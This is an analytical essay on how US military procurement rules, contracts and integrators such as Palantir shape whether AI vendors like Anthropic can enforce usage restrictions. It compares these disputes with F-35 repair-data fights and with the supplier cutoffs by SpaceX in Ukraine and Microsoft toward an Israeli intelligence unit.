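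**Add-on to an enterprise licence.** An agency that already pays for office software may add an AI assistant, such as Microsoft Copilot or Google Gemini, under the same agreement. Renegotiating the AI terms means reopening the whole agreement, so the existing commercial terms usually stay in place. This helps the vendor only if those terms already contain the restriction it wants. If they don't cover autonomous weapons, for example, the vendor has to reopen the agreement to add a limit. The software seller may also have licensed the model from another developer, whose usage policy applies to the government only if the seller included it in the agreement.

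Officials must consider existing governmentwide contracts, including GSA's schedules, before they start a new commercial purchase. The Pentagon's rules on commercial software licences do not cover schedule purchases, so the terms GSA negotiated matter more. If GSA accepted the vendor's usage policy, a Pentagon buyer generally cannot override it.

This makes the restriction stable, but it also lets GSA change it for many buyers at once. Tillipman reported in March 2026 that GSA had drafted an AI clause requiring vendors to allow use for any lawful government purpose. The draft would also prohibit systems from refusing requests because of a vendor's discretionary policies. If the clause were added to the schedules, the vendor would have to win an exception from GSA to keep the restriction before any agency placed an order.

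In a **negotiated contract under FAR Part 15**, the Pentagon writes the request for proposals and can ask from the start for permission to use the model for any lawful purpose. A vendor can offer its model with an exception for autonomous weapons, but it may lose to a competitor that asks for no exceptions. Agencies have the most freedom to negotiate terms on use, transparency and data through this route, but they often avoid it for AI because it is slow.

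A Part 15 negotiation can also start from the vendor's terms. For commercial purchases above $9 million, officials generally combine Part 12 with the procedures in Part 15, and Part 12 prevails if the two conflict. A $50 million purchase of a public model could therefore involve a formal request for proposals and still begin with the vendor's licence. When the software is noncommercial, the default starting point is the Pentagon's draft. The minimum rights described in the previous section also apply, which makes a mission limit difficult to write.

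Under an other transaction agreement, neither side's terms apply automatically, so a vendor's restriction applies only if the parties negotiate it. In 2025 the Pentagon gave OpenAI, Google and xAI agreements like Anthropic's. A vendor with a clearly better model could insist on a restriction, but the Pentagon had four suppliers and could use the competition among them to bargain.

Leaving a use out of a contract without explicitly prohibiting it is risky for both sides. According to Tillipman, Anthropic has said that its Pentagon contracts never included fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance as use cases. If the agreement permits only the listed uses, both are prohibited. If the list merely describes the expected work, the Pentagon could argue that other uses are allowed. Two parties could sign the same list without realizing that they disagree about what it permits, and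 find out only when someone proposes a new use.

### From developer to integrator to military

Most military users reach Claude through Palantir's Maven system rather than through Anthropic's own agreement with the Pentagon. Tillipman points out that outsiders cannot tell whether the developer's prohibitions are enforceable unless they know which contract governs a given use.

Suppose that Anthropic's agreement with Palantir prohibits the use of Claude in fully autonomous weapons, but Palantir's contract with the Pentagon does not. If the Pentagon uses Claude in such a weapon, Anthropic would have a contract claim only against Palantir, and only if their agreement makes Palantir responsible for what its customers do. Anthropic could also refuse to supply Palantir with the next model. Neither the claim nor the refusal would directly stop the military from using the copy it already had.

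If Palantir includes the same words in its government contract, the Pentagon is bound by them, but it made its promise to Palantir, so normally only Palantir can enforce it. Anthropic would have to persuade Palantir to bring a claim against an important customer over a restriction that Palantir may never have wanted. A developer can improve its position by requiring the integrator to pass on the restriction and to enforce it on request. If the Pentagon were willing, it could also sign a short agreement directly with the developer, which would avoid the problem.

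Even if Anthropic's direct agreement with the Pentagon contains the restriction, it may not apply to Claude in Maven, because the Pentagon could say that it got that copy through Palantir, on Palantir's terms. To prevent this, the direct agreement would have to cover every copy of Claude, whatever its source.

Palantir could also promise the Pentagon broader rights than Anthropic has granted it. The Pentagon receives the rights in the licence under which it obtained the software, but a company ordinarily cannot pass on permissions it never held. If Palantir promised every lawful use while Anthropic had licensed only some uses, the Pentagon would cite Palantir's promise and Anthropic would cite its ownership of the model. Palantir would probably be in breach of its contract with one of them.

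The Pentagon can fairly complain that it bought a working system from one company and reasonably expected that company to sort out its suppliers' terms. A large military system may contain software from dozens of firms, each with its own usage policy. The developer can answer that the integrator knew the terms when it chose the model and should have disclosed them. By both arguments, the integrator bears much of the responsibility, yet it has the least incentive to point out a restriction that might lose it the contract.

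In its provisions on commercial software, the Department of War defines contractors to include suppliers at every level, so officials may not require Anthropic to surrender rights in Claude merely because it sells through Palantir. But the provisions neither require Palantir to pass on Anthropic's usage policy nor prevent it from switching to a model with fewer restrictions.

Anthropic, the developer, also cannot see how the military uses Claude in Maven, so it has to rely on what Palantir, the Pentagon or the press reveals. An audit right would help only if it covered Palantir's government customer and the auditors had the security clearances needed to examine a classified system.

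Even complete records of Claude's answers might not be enough to establish whether the military has broken the restriction on fully autonomous weapons. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that Claude was generating proposed targets in the US campaign in Iran. The weapon is not fully autonomous if an officer examines each proposal and decides whether to strike, but it may well be if another program sends the proposals straight to it. Claude could produce the same text in both cases. The difference lies in software or procedures that Anthropic did not build, so a developer that wants to verify compliance needs information about the whole system.

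### Protections that the government loses

Tillipman argued in Washington Technology that agencies buying AI commercially struggle to obtain enough transparency, audit rights, data protection and safeguards against dependence on one supplier. In Tillipman's view, this failure is more serious than companies restricting the government, but the public debate has concentrated on the restrictions and missed it. The rules that discourage officials from rewriting a usage policy also discourage them from demanding these protections.

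Under Part 12, officials may not require a commercial vendor to provide technical information that it does not normally give the public, except details of changes made at government expense. An essay in Notice & Comment, the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, argued that Part 12 is therefore "structurally ill-suited" to making vendors disclose model weights, training data or audit logs.

Buying a model for autonomous weapons as a commercial product could leave the Pentagon without the evidence it needs to judge a vendor's warnings. If a company says that its public model is too unreliable to select targets, the Pentagon cannot insist on seeing the company's unpublished tests. If the model were noncommercial, the Pentagon could order a study of its errors as part of the contract. In a commercial purchase, it can still run its own tests, which may be more relevant to combat, but without knowing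 what the training data contained or which failures the developer had already found.

The Pentagon can negotiate for such information, and as a very large customer it will sometimes succeed. Tillipman's claim is strongest for agencies with less bargaining power and for quick purchases on standard terms. It also applies to add-ons, where an agency may acquire an AI system without negotiating for it separately. Dependence on a supplier is harder to fix later, because an agency that has built its work around one model loses bargaining power at each contract renewal.

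Tillipman also warned that punishing Anthropic could make these contracts worse. Vendors that fear exclusion may accept whatever terms the government proposes, including ones that serve neither side well. The Pentagon might get broader permission to use a model but still lack the audit rights and test results that would help it decide when to rely on it.

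## Disputes over repair data and weapons software

The Pentagon came to depend on single suppliers long before it bought AI. Its own mechanics cannot fully repair some of its aircraft, ships and vehicles because the manufacturers control the drawings, procedures or parts that the work requires. Much of the evidence comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2025) covered five weapons programs and found "vendor lock", a reliance on one supplier caused by missing data or data rights, in all five. GAO chose programs with known data problems, so the result is weak evidence of how common vendor lock is. GAO also cites a broader Pentagon survey of more than 200 programs. Half of those that responded said gaps in data or rights had made it harder to hold competitions for repair work or to do the work themselves.

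### The F-35 fighter

The Pentagon chose Lockheed Martin to develop the F-35 in 2001, when it preferred to leave long-term maintenance to manufacturers. *Who Controls the Wrench*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how acquisition rules encouraged this approach, which often left the manufacturer in control of repair data. An office that expected Lockheed to maintain the aircraft had little reason to buy the data it would need to maintain them without the company.

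The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, blames "compliant Pentagon officials" for lopsided contracts under which Lockheed kept ownership of the design details and software code. But contractors normally keep ownership even when the government has unlimited rights, so ownership is a poor measure of the problem. Repairs depend on whether the Pentagon has received the data and may use them.

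GAO reported that F-35 mechanics lack the technical data to repair significant corrosion without contractor support, and that there are too few contractor staff to do the work quickly. The data that the program does receive are static copies, often out of date. Officials have to contract for access to the company's systems to see the current version.

Lockheed responds in NTD's *F-35 Stealth Fighter Only Mission Capable About Half the Time* that the government has unlimited access to all data for operation, maintenance, installation and training. Even if that is true, mechanics may still lack data they need. The law excludes detailed manufacturing or process data from these rights, and Pentagon specialists told GAO that maintenance quite often requires such data. To restore a corroded panel, for instance, a mechanic may need to know how the factory treated the metal. The Pentagon would call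 that maintenance data, and the manufacturer would call it process data. GAO asked Congress to consider clarifying how to treat data that fit both descriptions.

Lockheed also built ALIS, the software that tracks the F-35's parts and maintenance. In 2020 the Pentagon announced that it would replace ALIS after years of complaints from the units that used it. In 2023 GAO recommended that the Pentagon decide whether the government or the contractor should have primary responsibility for the F-35's information technology, what intellectual property the services would need, and what it would cost. GAO made this a priority recommendation and listed it as open.

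The Pentagon's attempts to buy better access to F-35 data came late. GAO found in 2014 that the program had no intellectual property strategy. In August 2022 Lockheed received a contract worth more than $7.6 billion for 129 aircraft. Defense Daily reported that the program office was then still working with the company on data-rights terms for up to 375 aircraft in that production lot and the next two. POGO's *Championing Responsible National Security Policy* noted that House appropriators also threatened to withhold money until the two sides agreed on terms for the sale of all the F-35's cost and technical data rights. In March 2025 the program was still buying an illustrated breakdown of the aircraft's parts, and it did not release an intellectual property strategy until that July, by which time Lockheed had delivered more than 1,000 aircraft.

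The delay has probably been expensive. Marine Corps Times (2023) reported GAO's warning that the obstacles to taking over more work from Lockheed would cost the government billions of dollars a year unless it found a cheaper strategy. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report*, only one F-35 in four could perform all of its missions at any given time in fiscal 2025, and the program office said that fixing readiness could cost $13.7 billion over five years. Besides missing data, parts shortages, poor training and delayed upgrades keep aircraft on the ground, and none of these figures isolates the cost of the missing data.

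### Britain and the F-35's source code

Britain had a separate dispute with the US government, rather than Lockheed, over the F-35. It had contributed about $2 billion to the aircraft's development, more than any other foreign partner, and planned to fly it from new aircraft carriers. Britain wanted access to the source code, the human-readable instructions that programmers edit to change software, so that it could maintain and upgrade its aircraft without American permission.

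In March 2006 Paul Drayson, Britain's minister for defence procurement, told US senators that his country could not buy the F-35 unless it could operate the aircraft independently. The outcome depended on US export controls and negotiation between the two governments, not on the DFARS, which covers contractors' obligations to the Pentagon rather than US obligations to allies. In May President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced that Britain would be able to operate, upgrade and maintain the aircraft while retaining its "operational sovereignty". Britain signed the agreement for the next phase of the program that December.

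The promise did not include the F-35's software code. In 2009 a Pentagon official told Reuters that no partner country would receive the code and that the United States would handle software upgrades itself. Britain later shared a laboratory in Florida that prepares mission data, the files an F-35 uses to recognise threats. Britain can therefore adapt the aircraft to a particular operation, but it still depends on the United States to change the underlying software.

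Britain threatened to withdraw before it had committed to production, when its money and political support still mattered. Even then, it obtained an assurance about what it could do rather than a copy of the code. A military that buys AI might similarly receive tools for adjusting a model but not the weights themselves. It could do much on its own until it needed a change that the tools did not allow.

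### Four other weapons programs

The other programs that GAO examined had narrower problems than the F-35, and each found a partial way around them.

| Program | What it lacked | Effect | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| F/A-18 fighter | Rights to radio-frequency cables, which it had sought for over a decade | Mechanics take cables from grounded aircraft | Bought a full technical data package with the last production lot |
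| Littoral Combat Ship | Data, parts and special tools for some systems, including engines | Repair of a crane motor waited two and a half weeks for the manufacturer | Contracted directly with component makers |
| Stryker combat vehicle | Unlimited rights in the base vehicle's data | Support contract without competition, about $534 million over five years | Made data rights a criterion in choosing a company to integrate a new weapon |
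| Virginia-class submarine | Data rights for certain components | Repairs follow manufacturers' schedules, and crews take parts from other submarines | Planned to stock parts with long delivery times |

The Stryker is the clearest comparison because the same program tried to buy data in two situations. Over the years, it sought unlimited rights to the base vehicle's data but failed to get them. When it chose a company to integrate a new medium-calibre weapon, it rated bidders more favourably if they offered broader rights, and it obtained a complete technical data package for the weapon and its integration with the vehicle. The Pentagon cannot require bidders to give up more than the standard rights, but it can let them compete on how much they offer. The Army still depends on the prime contractor for the base vehicle. The $534 million is the price of that whole support contract, so it overstates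 what the missing data cost the Army.

The F/A-18 program used a different source of leverage, the order for its final aircraft, to negotiate a special licence that sorts the data into three groups. The government can share the first group with anyone. It can give the second group to another company unless the work involves a new part or a critical safety item, in which case the manufacturer gets the first chance to do the work. The third group is 20 system specifications that only a few officials may see when they need them. This compromise protects the manufacturer mainly where safety or new business is at stake.

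Many programs have failed to reach such a deal. In the Pentagon's survey, nearly half of the programs that responded said the price quoted for data, software or rights was not fair and reasonable, and most had been unable to overcome the barriers they faced. Contractors may set these prices partly to make up for the future repair work they give up when they sell repair data. GAO's evidence comes from officials and does not include the companies' side of these negotiations.

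Some contractors also keep control because the Pentagon loses track of its own rights. Programs receive thousands of drawings and manuals, and staff struggle to check them. F/A-18 officials sample 5 percent of each delivery and return all of it if they find an error. They told GAO that they rejected 80 percent of deliveries because of improper markings. On the F-15, a search of old contracts showed that the government already had full rights to a part that had been causing trouble. An office without such records might have paid for the same rights again.

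### What contractors may write on their data

Restrictive markings matter because an official who sees "proprietary" on a drawing may hesitate to give it to another company, even if the contract allows it. Two recent decisions by the Federal Circuit, the appeals court that reviews many government contract disputes, limit what companies can write in these markings but still let them mark their data.

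*The Boeing Company v. Secretary of the Air Force* (Federal Circuit, 2020) concerned data for a warning and survivability system on the F-15. Boeing delivered the data with unlimited rights, but added a notice to third parties that it retained rights of its own. The Air Force rejected the deliveries because the notice was not one of the markings listed in the contract. Boeing lost before the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals, a tribunal for military contract disputes, and then appealed.

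The Federal Circuit ruled that the list covers only markings that restrict the government, so it does not cover a notice that restricts only other companies. Otherwise, the court reasoned, a contractor would in practice lose all its rights in any technical data it delivered, even though it still owned them. The judges did not decide whether Boeing's notice restricted the government, and returned that question to the board.

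The board never answered the question, because the parties settled in November 2022, more than five years after the Air Force's formal decision. The agreement, attached to the Armed Services Board of Contract Appeals' *Appeal of The Boeing Company* (2022), contains a new notice that identifies Boeing as the owner. The notice lets outside recipients use the data for government contracts but requires permission from Boeing or the government for any other use. The Air Force kept its unlimited rights, accepted the data it had rejected solely because of the earlier notice, and took no position on whether Boeing still had trade secrets in them.

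Boeing could therefore still warn companies against using its data commercially, but it could not stop the Air Force from giving the data to a competitor for government work. The decision has had some practical benefit for both sides. F/A-18 officials told GAO that they had used a court ruling about data ownership on the F-15 to write contract language and markings that simplified deliveries.

The Federal Circuit's *FlightSafety International Inc. v. Secretary of the Air Force* (2025) concerned 21 drawings from FlightSafety, a subcontractor supplying visual systems for C-5 transport aircraft simulators. Both sides agreed that the drawings were commercial data developed entirely with private money. The Air Force still objected to markings such as "proprietary", which it said would make it impracticable to buy the equipment competitively later.

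FlightSafety argued that officials could challenge only its claim to have funded the work, which was undisputed. The court disagreed because, on that theory, a contractor could mark a drawing to say that the government had no rights in it, and the government would be bound by the marking. The company also argued that the government could use data needed for maintenance only for maintenance and related purposes, not to buy from a competitor. The court rejected this too, because the statute defines the category by the kind of data, not by what the government uses the data for.

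The court rejected all three of FlightSafety's proposed markings. "Proprietary" implied that officials had to keep the drawings confidential, and "rights reserved" did not specify which rights. In the last version, FlightSafety acknowledged the government's unrestricted rights but cited rules that did not apply to the drawings, which the court found confusing.

Companies may still mark privately funded commercial data if the markings accurately describe the government's rights. They have a strong reason to do so, because the government is not liable for releasing unmarked data. For commercial data outside the maintenance category and a few others, the government generally cannot use the data to manufacture more of the product or release the data without permission. The court did not decide where maintenance data ends and manufacturing data begins. Nobody claimed that the 21 drawings were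 manufacturing data, and the parties had already agreed to treat them all as maintenance data or its equivalent.

The ruling concerns technical data, so it would not normally apply to a commercial AI model, which the Pentagon acquires under the vendor's software licence. But if a court classified a model's weights as technical data, the ruling would strengthen the Pentagon's claim to unrestricted rights in them.

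### The campaign for a military right to repair

A military "right to repair" would give the armed forces the data, parts and tools they need to fix their own equipment, usually on terms set in advance. On 30 April 2025 Hegseth ordered the Army to seek such provisions in its existing contracts and include them in new ones. The order cannot change a signed contract, so a company that already controls the data can refuse an amendment or charge for it.

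Some members of Congress wanted a rule so that repair access would not depend on each contract negotiation. The Senate's defense bill for fiscal 2025 would have required contractors to provide "parts, tools, and information" on a fair and reasonable basis (Regulatory Oversight, 2024). Industry groups opposed the provision, and Congress left it out of the final act.

The Senate tried again the next year with a fiscal 2026 bill that would have required Pentagon contracts, with some exceptions, to obligate companies to provide the data needed to operate and sustain the equipment. Roll Call (2025) reported that contractors responded with a lobbying and publicity campaign. The House bill also addressed access to repair data, and the Trump administration supported reform, but negotiators dropped the provisions from the act that became law in December 2025.

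The fiscal 2027 proposal goes further. According to National Security Journal (2026), the House Armed Services Committee adopted an amendment from Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, that would give the Pentagon government purpose rights by default in technical data and software, unless the contractor provided evidence to the contrary. Under the existing statute, in a challenge over who funded a commercial product, officials must presume that the company paid for development unless they can prove otherwise. The amendment would reverse that presumption. Its effect on AI vendors would depend on how the final text treated commercial software. If the text covered their models, the Pentagon could share them with competing companies for government work.

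The full House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. The Senate version then failed to reach the floor, by 50 votes to 46, though POGO noted that negotiators could still work from the committee's text. Robertson (2026) reported in *Defense right to repair spurs debate over contractors' IP rights* that both versions endorsed a military right to repair. In late October, *Decoding the Right-to-Repair Debate* (Jovovic, 2026) still described control of defense intellectual property as a contentious issue that lawmakers had to balance.

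Contractors and their supporters argue that companies will invest less in defense technology if they lose control of what they sell to the military. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, pointed out that many of these products also have commercial uses, and called the fiscal 2026 legislation "a solution in search of a problem". This argument is strongest for components that a company developed with its own money and sells elsewhere, and weaker for government-funded work, where existing rules already give the Pentagon broad rights.

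Opponents also doubt that lack of access to repair data is the main reason equipment sits idle. Lexington Institute's *Beware the Pentagon’s “Right to Repair” Crusade* cited a GAO study of Army ground vehicles in which a lack of parts accounted for 70 percent of the Bradley Fighting Vehicle's readiness shortfalls. This is a fair reason not to expect too much from new data rights, which do not themselves provide trained mechanics or spare parts. But the two causes overlap. The F/A-18 is short of cables partly because only one company has the rights to make them, and a survey that listed the reason as "parts" would not show this.

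Reformers reply that the contractors are mainly protecting income from repairs. In a letter to the National Defense Industrial Association, a contractors' group, Senator Elizabeth Warren called its objections "unproven conjectures and self-serving projections". POGO added that companies threaten to void warranties and that a monopoly on maintenance can bring them long-term profits. Some intellectual property scholars quoted by Robertson believe the proposals would still protect patents and trade secrets.

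The armed services have supplied some of the reformers' best evidence. Senators Warren and Sheehy, who belong to opposite parties, collected statements from military leaders who wanted more access to training, technical data and tools. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines ‘significant’ issues* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Marine Corps' second-in-command described "significant" problems caused by contractors' limits on repair data. These officials know what mechanics cannot do, but they have less reason to consider whether companies would raise their prices or decline to bid. GAO identified both as risks when the Pentagon asks for more data than it needs.

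### How the Pentagon regained control

In these disputes, contractors generally kept control of the data when the Pentagon had not bought it while companies were still competing for the work. Pentagon specialists told GAO that programs have the most leverage early, and the Stryker's two attempts support that view. But officials cannot always predict what they will need decades later. Buying the standard rights early also would not have settled what counts as process data on the F-35, because that problem comes from the statute.

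The Pentagon later bought some of the data it had originally failed to acquire. This worked best when officials had something else to offer, such as the last F/A-18 order. The F-35 program is still buying its data piece by piece. Existing statutes also helped. The Air Force won its dispute with FlightSafety over drawings it hadn't paid to develop, because Congress had already given the government rights in maintenance data. New legislation has so far done more to put pressure on vendors than to give the government access to data.

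Changing suppliers played a smaller part. None of GAO's five programs replaced the original manufacturer of the whole system, although the Stryker program held competitions for some services and the Littoral Combat Ship program bypassed the shipbuilder and went directly to component makers. The Pentagon has agreements with several AI developers, so it may find a model easier to replace than a submarine, unless it has built its work around one of those developers.

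### Control over repairs, not missions

None of these contractors tried to decide which missions the military could carry out. Missing corrosion data can ground an F-35 whether the pilot was going to train or to bomb a target. The companies were protecting future sales, so the two sides could often try to negotiate a price. Anthropic's prohibitions have a different purpose, and paying more would not make a model reliable enough for autonomous weapons or resolve an objection to mass surveillance.

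The Pentagon's complaint about operational independence applies better to vendors' limits on AI. A commander who cannot get an aircraft repaired and one whose model refuses a request both depend on a company's decision, and Britain's demand for source code came from a similar fear. But technical data lets mechanics do work that the contractor would otherwise do, whereas a usage restriction leaves the military physically able to act and makes the action a breach of contract.

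FlightSafety is the closest case to a dispute over how the military may use what it buys, because the company wanted to limit the Air Force's use of maintenance data to maintenance and related work. The company lost because neither the statute nor the contract clause contained that limit. A court would face a different question if a vendor had written its ban on autonomous weapons into a commercial software licence and the Pentagon had accepted it.

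## Disputes over services that a supplier could restrict or switch off

A supplier of satellite links or cloud accounts can limit or end a customer's use overnight, without going to court, because the service works only while the supplier runs it. AI developers that run models on their own computers have similar control. By contrast, a military can keep flying an aircraft for a while without the manufacturer's drawings.

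SpaceX restricted Ukraine's satellite communications, and Microsoft restricted an Israeli intelligence unit's use of its services in 2025. Google, by contrast, left a Pentagon AI project in 2018 without trying to restrict it.

### Starlink before the Pentagon paid for it

Starlink is a satellite internet network that SpaceX owns and operates, and customers connect to it through portable terminals. Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, activated the service in Ukraine after Russia's invasion in 2022, and the company supplied thousands of terminals, according to The Record's *Ukraine says Elon Musk's Starshield service restored after restrictions disrupted drone missions*. Ukrainian troops soon relied on the commercial service for their drones and artillery.

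SpaceX can restrict the service by withholding coverage from an area (geofencing), deactivating particular terminals, or dropping the connection when a terminal moves too fast. These controls depend on a terminal's location and movement, which are weak evidence of its purpose. For example, a speed limit that hampers attack drones also hampers the drones that try to shoot them down.

SpaceX's terms of use for Starlink are less clear than its controls on the service. Its public terms have described Starlink as not designed or intended for "offensive or defensive weaponry", which reads more like a product warning than a ban. Musk has stated a different limit, saying that commercial Starlink is for civilian or defensive purposes and that nobody may use it for offensive operations.

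In the most famous story about a Starlink restriction, the biographer Walter Isaacson wrongly claimed in 2023 that Elon Musk had secretly told engineers to turn off coverage near Crimea during a Ukrainian drone attack on the Russian fleet. TheWrap's *Elon Musk Biographer Retracts Account of Starlink Crimean Blackout* reported Musk's reply that SpaceX "did not deactivate anything" because it had never activated coverage there. Isaacson then accepted that the Ukrainians had only thought they had coverage and had asked Musk to enable it. In a further correction, quoted by KRDO, he said that Musk had reaffirmed an existing policy that night.

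The Washington Post also corrected the extract it had published from the book. It wrote in the correction, quoted by The Daily Wire, that Musk had "already disabled" coverage near the coast, while Musk says it was never on. In both versions, he refused a request rather than cutting off an attack in progress. He argued that agreeing would have made SpaceX "explicitly complicit in a major act of war", according to Fortune (2023). The corrected story makes his decision easier to defend as a supplier's choice about what to provide. But the Ukrainians still planned an attack without knowing about a limit that would defeat it.

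In July 2025 Reuters cited three anonymous sources who said that Musk had ordered a senior engineer to cut Starlink coverage in areas including Kherson in September 2022, while Ukraine was retaking territory there (Deccan Herald, *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory*, 2025). Brovko, summarising the report for the Ukrainian news site Babel, wrote that engineers deactivated at least a hundred terminals. Drones and artillery lost their links near Beryslav, where Ukrainian forces were trying to encircle Russian troops, according to Kyiv Independent's *Musk ordered Starlink shutdown during Ukraine's 2022 Kherson counteroffensive, Reuters reports*. If the sources are right, this was a much more serious step than the refusal over Crimea, because troops were already using the service.

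### Starshield and the limits of 2026

In 2023 the Pentagon agreed to help pay for Ukraine's access to Starlink, the Kyiv Independent reported. This gave it influence over SpaceX but no power to give the company orders. In April 2024, when Russian troops were also using Starlink, senior US official John Plumb doubted that the Pentagon was "in a position to make them do these things", such as restricting service to a list of Ukrainian terminals (Defense One, *Pentagon can't force Starlink to block service to Russians, US official says*, 2024). Plumb told Bloomberg that May that the Pentagon was blocking Russian use, so persuasion seems to have worked.

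Ukraine also gained access to Starshield, the military version of Starlink, though the service is less independent of SpaceX than its name suggests. Himes (2026), the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, explained in a letter to Musk that the US government buys Starshield for Ukraine under a contract and that it runs on the commercial Starlink satellites. SpaceX is separately developing systems that the government will own. Musk's statement that the US government owns and controls "Starshield systems" may be truer of those systems than of the service Ukraine was using.

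On the night of 13 October 2026, Ukrainian terminals began losing connection when they moved too fast. Nobody had warned the troops. One Ukrainian corps reported that drones lost contact for 10 to 20 seconds at only 110 to 120 kilometres per hour, according to The Record. The drones kept flying but were harder to control, and slowing down made them easier for Russia to hit. At least one unit cancelled missions. Connections improved within two days at speeds of up to 160 kilometres per hour, and the restrictions lasted until 24 October, according to a letter from two senators published by the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026).

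Ukraine reported a new speed cap of 161 kilometres per hour from 9 November. It applied over the front line and Russian-occupied territory but not over Ukrainian-held land, according to YAC News' *Militaries' reliance on SpaceX leaves wartime communications in one company's hands* (2026). Russia's jet-powered Shahed attack drones fly much faster than that, so interceptors that stayed under the cap could not catch them. President Volodymyr Zelensky said that Ukraine was intercepting about 70 percent of Russia's fastest drones. Officials have published no figure for the deaths or damage caused by the restrictions.

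SpaceX said it had changed nothing in November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Senators Urge SpaceX to Preserve Records on Ukraine Starshield Limits* (2026). Some limits were older. isstracker.pl's *Former Ukraine official calls for stricter restrictions on Russian use of Starlink* reproduces a May interview in which a former Ukrainian official described speed restrictions in parts of the occupied territories. The two sides may therefore disagree partly about what counts as a new restriction.

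### Who gave the order

Officials, SpaceX and the press have given incompatible accounts of the October limits. Musk said the US military and ultimately the president decided on them. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (Banco and Slattery, 2026) attributes the claim in its title to unnamed sources. The White House called the disruption a "technical malfunction", and a senior official denied that President Trump had asked for it, according to h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026).

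Other evidence suggests that Musk restricted the service. CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say* also relied on unnamed sources. According to YAC News, The Wall Street Journal found that Musk had personally ordered the restrictions and that Trump later called to ask him to lift them. Carter (2026) reported in *Hegseth points to Starshield 'terms of service' in Ukraine speed cap dispute* that Hegseth denied the Pentagon had ordered the limits and pointed to Starshield's terms of service.

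If the Journal is right, the US president had to ask the supplier to restore a military service that the government had paid for. Reuters's account would instead mean that the government used the supplier's controls against an ally that depended on the service but had not signed the contract. In a letter that Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) published, a group of House members found both possibilities alarming and warned that either would lead foreign customers to conclude that American technology was unreliable.

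The contract should settle whether SpaceX could act alone, but the public debate has proceeded without its text. Himes insisted that running Starshield on commercial satellites "in no way" authorises SpaceX to change the service unilaterally. Hegseth's reference to terms of service implies that the company had kept some right to do so. The GSA terms described earlier would prevent a vendor from suspending service during a dispute, but only if the contract included them. The senators complained that SpaceX had not explained the contractual basis for the limits, and asked it to preserve every clause on speed, permitted uses, geofencing, suspension and notice. Any hosted AI contract could sensibly cover the same subjects.

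The Pentagon's inspector general declined a request from nine senators to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine. The office called the dispute a contractual matter and suggested that the senators ask the Air Force and Space Force, according to ABC News' *Pentagon inspector general declines to investigate Starlink disruptions in Ukraine* (2026). Himes said it was difficult to keep supporting funding for SpaceX's government-owned systems until the company answered questions.

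Ukraine could not easily switch suppliers. By May 2026 it was using more than 70,000 Starlink terminals. The Kyiv Independent reported that the European operator OneWeb offered an alternative for some government and defense uses but would not comment on whether it could match Starlink's scale. An expert quoted by Supercluster said that European systems could not supply all the services Ukraine needed. *Ukraine Prioritizes Developing National Satellite Communications System* (Lapaiev, 2025) describes plans for a national satellite system that Ukraine's armed forces announced in 2025, but that system could not help them the following autumn. The Pentagon has a similar gap, since its program to reserve commercial satellites for wartime had signed up only companies that monitor space, and none that provide communications.

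The Pentagon's fear that an AI vendor could interfere during an operation looks much more reasonable after October 2026, at least for models the vendor runs itself.

### Microsoft and an Israeli intelligence unit

On 6 August 2025 The Guardian and two partner outlets reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, to store vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls from Gaza and the West Bank. Nine days later Microsoft announced a formal review by the law firm Covington & Burling, with technical help from an independent consultancy. Microsoft (2025) said that its standard terms prohibited storing calls obtained through "broad or mass surveillance of civilians". The company was therefore enforcing a term that already applied to its ordinary customers.

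Microsoft used its own business records to check whether its customer had broken this rule. It did not access customer content during the review, according to Capacity (2025). The records showed how much Azure storage the Israeli defence ministry was using in the Netherlands, and that it was using AI services, Reuters (2025) reported. Both details supported parts of The Guardian's account.

Such records can show that a customer stores an unusual amount of data in an unexpected place, but not whether the files are intercepted calls or maintenance logs. Microsoft had help interpreting them from the journalists' sources. In a letter quoted by Common Dreams, the company's president, Brad Smith, thanked The Guardian for its reporting. A vendor whose customer works on classified networks may never get such help.

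On 25 September, Smith (2025) told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had "ceased and disabled a set of services" to the unit. The decision covered specified subscriptions, including some cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft did not end its relationship with the ministry and continued to provide cybersecurity services to Israel, according to GeekWire. Smith justified the decision on commercial grounds as well as on privacy. He wrote that Microsoft was a company, not a government, and that "we decide what products and services to offer to our customers".

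The unit may have kept its recordings after losing Microsoft as a supplier. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved the data out of the Dutch data centre in early August, soon after the first article appeared, and that intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. Microsoft made its decision seven weeks after the first report, which gave the unit ample time to leave. A faster shutdown might have prevented the move, but Microsoft would have had to act on a newspaper's allegations before checking them, and few military customers would want a supplier that did so.

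### Google and Project Maven

In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to analyse drone footage with AI, and Google worked on it as a subcontractor. Thousands of Google employees signed a protest letter in 2018. That June the company told staff it would not renew the contract when it expired the next year, and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms.

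Google stopped contributing to Maven but did not tell the Pentagon how it could use the project. Other companies continued the work, and Palantir, the integrator in the Claude case, took a leading role. Google dropped its pledges on weapons and surveillance in February 2025 and is now among the companies that have agreed to supply AI for the Pentagon's classified work.

### Comparing the cases

| | SpaceX in Ukraine | Microsoft in Israel | Google and Maven |
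|---|---|---|---|
| **Who hosted the service** | SpaceX | Microsoft | Google helped to develop a tool and had no running service to restrict |
| **What the supplier could observe** | Where terminals were and how fast they moved | Use of storage and AI services, but not content | Its own share of the work, but little of the later military use |
| **Substitutes** | None at the same scale | Other large cloud providers | Palantir and others |
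| **Whether the limit outlasted the next contract** | Some location and speed limits existed after the Pentagon began paying | It bound only Microsoft, and the unit reportedly planned to use Amazon | The work continued without Google, which later changed its policy |

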